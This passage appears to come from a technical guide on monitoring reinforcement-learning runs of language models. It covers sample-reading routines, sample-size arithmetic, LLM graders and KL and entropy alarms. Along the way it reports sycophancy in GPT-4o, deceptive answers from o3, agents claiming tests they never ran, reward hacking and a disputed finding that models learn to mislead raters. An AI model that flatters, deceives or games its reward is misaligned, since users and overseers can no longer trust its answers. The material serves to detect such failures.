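OpenAI later reported sycophancy tests in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052 (lower is better). In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main for free users and 75% less common for paid users.

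OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, which makes a good score on a similar test less convincing. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that less blatant flattery is an improvement, but warns that this kind of training could teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions later research by an outside nonprofit, Transluce, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

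Outsiders have a harder time checking whether testers' doubts can now block a launch, because companies rarely announce the versions they decide not to release.

### A reading routine

Both failures would have been easier to catch with a fixed routine for reading responses at every checkpoint. Five sets of responses cover most of what a reader needs:

- **Fixed prompts.** The same few dozen prompts, with the same sampling settings, make changes easy to see. Some should invite a known fault, such as a bad business plan presented by a proud owner. Others should be impossible to answer. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, it classified 87% of the responses from its o3 model as deceptive.
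- **Highest and lowest rewards.** The top responses show what the run is reinforcing, and the bottom ones may include good answers that the scorer wrongly rejected.
- **Random samples.** Only these show how common a fault is, because every other set is selected.
- **Longest responses.** These are where repetition, padding and unfinished reasoning are most likely to appear.
- **Side-by-side pairs.** The reader compares the policy's response with the reference policy's response to the same prompt, without knowing which is which.

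The second set could have exposed the sign error before the first update. Sorting the first batch by the reward passed to the optimizer would have put the gloomiest and most offensive continuations at the top. The sorting has to use the final reward, after all scaling and sign changes, or it will miss this kind of bug.

Someone reading an agent's samples needs to see the tool calls and their results as well as the final message, because they can't tell from the final message alone whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run.

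### How many samples to read

The pass@k formula also applies to faults. If a fault occurs in a fraction $f$ of responses, the chance of seeing it in $n$ random samples is $1-(1-f)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

| Share of responses with the fault | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
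| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the sign-error run, reading one sample would have been enough to reveal the fault once the model was writing only explicit text. A fault in 1% of responses is much harder to find, since reading 20 random samples gives an 18% chance of seeing it. Reading 20 at each of ten checkpoints raises the chance to 87%, if the fault is that common at all ten. Reaching a 95% chance would require 299 samples, which take about 15 hours to read at three minutes per 1,000-token response.

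The formula also assumes that the reader recognizes the fault every time. If the reader notices it only half the time, catching a fault that affects 1% of responses takes 598 samples. Finding none in 299 samples means the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of responses, but it doesn't rule the fault out.

Choosing the right prompts can greatly reduce the number of responses to read. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for an opinion on the user's own idea, and the model flatters the user in half of its replies to them. Flattery then appears in 0.5% of all responses, and a reader needs about 598 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. Five responses to such prompts give a 97% chance.

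### Language models as readers

A language model can read thousands of responses at each checkpoint, but small samples limit what it can find. Baldo and colleagues' second model read 32 responses at a time. A sample of that size has a 97% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of responses, but only a 28% chance of including one that affects 1%.

For GPT-5, OpenAI used a language model with web access to identify factual errors in responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. People independently checked the claims the model had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did, so the 25% disagreement rate is not the model's error rate.

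An agreement rate also needs a baseline. If 90% of claims are true, a grader that calls every claim true agrees with a perfect checker 90% of the time and catches no errors. For monitoring, it is more useful to know what share of real faults the grader misses and what share of good responses it wrongly flags. A team can estimate both by having people label a few hundred responses, including some that the grader did not flag.

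A model that reads responses can save people a lot of work even if it makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses have a fault, and the model catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 80 faulty responses and 495 good ones. Using the flagged share as the fault rate would give 5.75%, almost six times the true figure. But a person needs to read only 20 flagged responses for about a 95% chance of seeing the fault, compared with 299 responses chosen at random.

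People also need to judge how serious the flagged responses are. OpenAI's graders scored gpt-5-main significantly worse than GPT-4o on one category of prohibited sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the responses and confirmed that they broke the rules, but judged the violations to be of low severity.

A grader that checks for one named fault will miss the others. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes test sets that the company added with an October 2025 update, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, a concern the GPT-4o update had raised months earlier. Asking a grader to list any differences between two sets of responses may reveal faults that no existing test covers, though a person still has to check the list.

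### Limits of human impressions

People often disagree about which response is better. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, two labelers chose the same continuation out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. One reader's preference between two good responses is therefore weak evidence of which is better, although one reader would have been enough to identify the failure in the sign-error run.

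Readers can also agree with one another and still reward the wrong thing. In the same study, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary 89% of the time. The researchers disagreed, because they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspect that labelers worked quickly by choosing copied text, which is easy to check. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences. Copying kept its summaries accurate (29 of 30 on news articles, against 6 of 30 for the untrained model), so the labelers' preference had some basis.

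A policy might learn to persuade its readers that wrong answers are right. A paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference reported that training on human feedback can unintentionally have this effect. *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans"* found major bugs in that paper's code that made the training unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs for one experiment, the reviewers found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Readers should therefore check facts and run code where they can.

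Readers also get used to what they see. When Ziegler and colleagues tried having labelers rate samples from 1 to 10, the scores drifted during training as the labelers adjusted to the changing policy. An engineer who reads every checkpoint could gradually accept flattery or padding in the same way. Comparing samples in blind pairs with those of the reference policy helps because the reference policy doesn't change. If a reader has no preference, one model or the other will win 15 or more of 20 pairs about 4% of the time.

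## Thresholds, waiting times and automatic stops

OpenAI's researchers were asleep while the sign error ruined their GPT-2 run. A rule chosen in advance can pause a run at any hour. It needs a metric, a limit for that metric, and a waiting time before acting. Several authors have published limits, but very few have tested them on runs that weren't used to set them.

### An entropy floor and a KL ceiling

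Verma recommends watching token entropy, the standard deviation of the reward, KL to reference, the gradient norm and, for agents, the share of outputs that can't be parsed. He would intervene when entropy stays below 0.10 for about 10 steps, treats a KL above about 0.5 as too much drift, and caps the gradient norm at 1.0. He calls these limits starting points, not universal values. By his account, most failing runs show trouble in these metrics 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

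The entropy floor gives less warning when entropy collapses faster. His coding agent's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. If it fell in a straight line, it crossed 0.10 at about step 25, and the alarm would have come at about step 35, after the collapse was complete. His first search agent's entropy fell more slowly, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If that fall was also a straight line, the alarm would have come at about step 196.

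An entropy floor can also stop a good run. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. In one healthy run, entropy fell to 0.04 early on. The success rate then jumped from 28% to 59% between steps 65 and 72 and later peaked at 87.5%. A floor of 0.10 would probably have stopped this run just before its biggest improvement. Other agents collapsed to a success rate of zero, and their entropy then recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52, far above the floor.

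### Why KL limits differ twentyfold

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives 3 to 10 nats as a healthy range for KL, up to 20 times Verma's maximum of 0.5. Roitman measures KL over the whole response, while Verma's chapter on thresholds does not specify whether its limit is per token or per response. Verma's limit is much stricter than Roitman's if it is per response, but much looser if it is per token, because a 500-token response at the limit would have a total KL of 250 nats.

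Response length also matters, because total KL grows with the number of tokens. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides each response's KL by its number of tokens, so Roitman's upper value of 10 nats would be logged as 0.01 nats per token for a 1,000-token response.

Healthy KL values also vary between tasks and training setups. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) reports a 128-step GRPO run with an average KL of about 0.50, which probably exceeded Verma's limit at many steps if the units match. The run still improved its main downstream score and showed no sustained reward hacking. In the PPO runs in *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the average KL to the reference was between 0.004 and 0.009, so it could rise to 50 times its usual value without reaching 0.5.

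A limit that works for one algorithm can fail immediately in another. GSPO needs a much narrower clip range than GRPO, and Verma warns that using GRPO's value of 0.2 with GSPO makes the loss undefined and the gradient norm about a million at the first step.

### Setting limits from healthy runs

A team can avoid the problem of units by basing its limits on its own healthy runs. For an entropy floor, it could find the lowest level that entropy stayed under for 10 consecutive steps in each run, then use the lowest of these values. If the next healthy run resembles the $n$ earlier ones, the chance that its entropy stays below the floor for 10 consecutive steps is $1/(n+1)$. Four runs give a 20% chance of a false alarm, and 19 runs give 5%. Adding limits on other metrics raises the chance of a false alarm.

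The comparison runs should use the same model, task, response length and software. KL normally grows during training, so its limit should rise with the step number. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) examined reward hacking in a text-to-image model and found that reward statistics differed drastically between prompts, so an alarm based on these statistics needs a fixed set of prompts. KL spiked sharply in that study, but the spike alone was not enough to tell which of several rewards the model was exploiting.

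### Controls that act during training

Some trainers enforce a limit automatically. PPO often makes several passes over each batch, and a target-KL rule skips the remaining updates on that batch once the update KL exceeds a set value, such as 0.015. The rule can't undo the update that crossed the limit. It also does nothing in a run with one update per batch, because there are no updates left to skip.

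The original PPO paper also proposed an adaptive penalty on the update KL. After each batch, the trainer compares the measured KL $d$ with a target and changes the penalty coefficient:

$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases} 2\beta & \text{if } d > 1.5\,d_{\text{target}},\\ \beta/2 & \text{if } d < d_{\text{target}}/1.5.\end{cases}$$

With a target of 0.01, the KL penalty coefficient doubles when the update KL is above 0.015 and halves when it is below about 0.0067. OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments used the same idea to control the KL to the reference model.

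A trainer can also discard a minibatch whose average importance ratio is extreme, for example above 10. This catches widespread changes but not rare outliers. If one token in 10,000 has a ratio of 1,000 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the average is only 1.1. A limit on the maximum would catch that token, but it would discard more minibatches as responses get longer.

Once a trainer controls a metric, the metric mostly shows that the control is working. In the sign-error run, KL to reference probably looked normal because the trainer was holding it near its target. Engineers therefore need to log how hard each control is working:

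| Control | Curve it holds down or steady | Number to log as well |
|---|---|---|
| Target-KL stop | update KL | updates completed per batch |
| Adaptive KL penalty | the KL it targets | penalty coefficient |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | token entropy | bonus coefficient |
| Skipping minibatches | ratios in the updates that remain | share of minibatches skipped |
| Gradient clipping | gradient norm after clipping | gradient norm before clipping |

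Suppose a PPO run normally completes 16 updates per batch before reaching its target KL, and later completes only three. The final KL for each batch looks the same, but each update now moves the policy much further.

### How long to wait

Verma estimates that reward and loss trailed his models' real ability by 50 to 100 steps, so a reward curve that has been flat for ten steps is not a reason to stop a run. He recommends waiting longer than the lag measured in your own runs.

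One way to measure how far the reward lags behind the held-out score is to correlate the two curves at time shifts from 0 to 150 steps and pick the shift with the highest correlation. If the reward at step 170 tends to follow the held-out score at step 100, the correlation should peak at a shift of 70 steps.

This method can give a meaningless answer, because two curves that rise in straight lines have a correlation of 1 at every shift. Correlating the changes in each curve is safer than correlating their levels. Verma's code considers only shifts in which the reward trails the held-out score, so it can't detect a reward that moves first. Long shifts also leave little data. For example, a 250-step run has only 100 overlapping steps at a shift of 150. And if the team evaluates every 50 steps, interpolating between the scores will not show whether the lag is 50 or 75 steps.

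Waiting also conflicts with early warning. If trouble appears 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks, a team that always waits 100 steps may lose the run. Verma deals with this by reading three curves together:

| Reward | Share of unanimous groups | Held-out score | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | low or moderate | not yet moved | lag | continue |
| Flat | high | flat | too few groups with anything to learn from | change the data, reward or grouping |
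| Flat | high | improving | learning from the remaining groups | continue and inspect those groups |
| Rising | any | falling | reward hacking | stop and audit the reward |

The table has no row for a flat reward with a falling held-out score, a pattern that Verma describes in one chapter for his search agent. A fall in the held-out score larger than the sampling error is a reason to stop the run, regardless of the reward.

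Even a success rate of zero can be temporary. Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter agent three times with the same settings and different random seeds. Two runs fell to zero within 30 steps. One stayed there for 27 consecutive evaluations, while the other recovered after three and averaged 72.4% over its last six. The third run reached 71.9% before it fell to zero at about step 85 and stayed there. Stopping after three consecutive zeros would have ended all three runs, including the one that recovered. Stopping after four would have kept that run and ended the first failed run at about step 35 of 150. This threshold of four is chosen in hindsight, but a single extra evaluation can decide whether a run that would recover is stopped.

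### Summarizing stability in four numbers

Chen and colleagues summarized the stability of PPO runs with four numbers, aggregated over three random seeds. They compared plain PPO with their own method, which divides the reward among sentences and then among tokens. Lower values are supposed to indicate more stable training.

| Summary, steps 5,000–6,000 | Plain PPO | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL to reference | 0.0052 | 0.0084 |
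| Average change in the PPO objective between log entries | 0.0111 | 0.0072 |
| Average variance of reward scores in a batch | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Variance of entropy over time | 2.95 | 2.85 |

The summaries conflict on which method is more stable. Plain PPO has the lower KL and reward variance, but GPT-4o-mini judged the new method's responses better in about 53% of comparisons and plain PPO's better in 36.5%. The gap in the PPO objective was much larger in the first 1,000 steps, at 0.0113 against 0.0010, but the objective carries almost no information about quality.

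It is also unclear what the ± values measure. The paper gives the early value for its own method as 0.0010 ± 0.0130. An average absolute change can't be negative, and the standard deviation of three such values can't exceed about 1.7 times their mean. The ± must therefore measure something other than the spread between seeds, so readers can't use it to tell whether the gap between methods exceeds that spread. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the summaries predict collapse, though they can help compare finished runs.

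### Testing whether a warning predicts collapse

A fair test of an alarm rule needs many failed and healthy runs, and the rule has to be fixed before anyone applies it to them. Failure has to be defined independently of the metric the rule uses. The results should include the share of failures caught, the share of healthy runs flagged, and how early each alarm came. If the true share of failures caught is near half, estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 failed runs.

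Wang ran a small version of this test with ALFWorld agents that received a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, their rewards differed almost entirely because of this bonus, and GRPO magnified the differences by dividing by the standard deviation. The agents learned to stay in predictable situations and stopped completing tasks. Wang's alarm required a fall in entropy, prediction accuracy of at least 95%, and episodes lasting at least 95% of the maximum length.

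Wang chose the thresholds from four collapsed runs, then tested the rule on three other collapsed runs and eleven healthy ones. It detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm. A required 10-step wait would have used up most of the shortest warning. With so few runs, the results are also compatible with a true hit rate as low as 37% or a false-alarm rate as high as 36%. The rule is also specific to one kind of failure. It would have missed the 8-billion-parameter run that stayed at zero for 27 evaluations, because that run's episodes did not reach the maximum length.

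*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a fair test, comparing 100 failed training runs with 200 matched healthy ones. Its benchmark covers pretraining and fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. When 2% of the training budget remained before failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. At 10% before failure, the language models did so 61% to 67% of the time. In a 1,000-step run, those points are 20 and 100 steps before failure, so the evidence is weakest at the longer end of Verma's warning period.

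The monitors also ran during training, with one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs. The best one caught 41% of failures. Language models given the full context caught no more than decision trees that used only statistics of the curves. A simple KL threshold did better, but 38 of the 100 failures were labeled using the same KL criterion, so its success is partly circular.

Alarms within single responses may also come too late to prevent a collapse. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), an entropy-based alarm detected every failure in one model's responses but gave early warning of only about 4% of them.

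### The cost of a wrong alarm

Whether an alarm is worth using depends on how often runs fail. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, where a third of the runs failed, the best monitor would flag 41 failures and about 40 healthy runs, so about half of its alarms would be false. If only 10% of a team's runs fail, then of 1,000 runs the same monitor would flag 41 failures and 180 healthy runs, and about four in five alarms would be false.

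The action an alarm triggers matters just as much. Suppose each caught failure saves 400 training steps, so the 41 caught failures save 16,400. If every alarm ends the run and each false alarm wastes 400 steps of good training, the 180 false alarms waste 72,000 steps. If an alarm only pauses the run for an evaluation that takes the equivalent of 20 steps, all 221 alarms take 4,420. The second policy saves more steps than it uses, provided that the evaluation can distinguish failing runs from healthy ones.

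A system that pauses runs automatically should also keep older checkpoints. In one of Wang's runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate began to fall at about step 45 and reached zero at step 85, so a checkpoint from step 75 would already have been badly damaged. Wang resumed another collapsed run after removing the division by the standard deviation that had caused the collapse, but its success rate stayed at zero for 11 evaluations.
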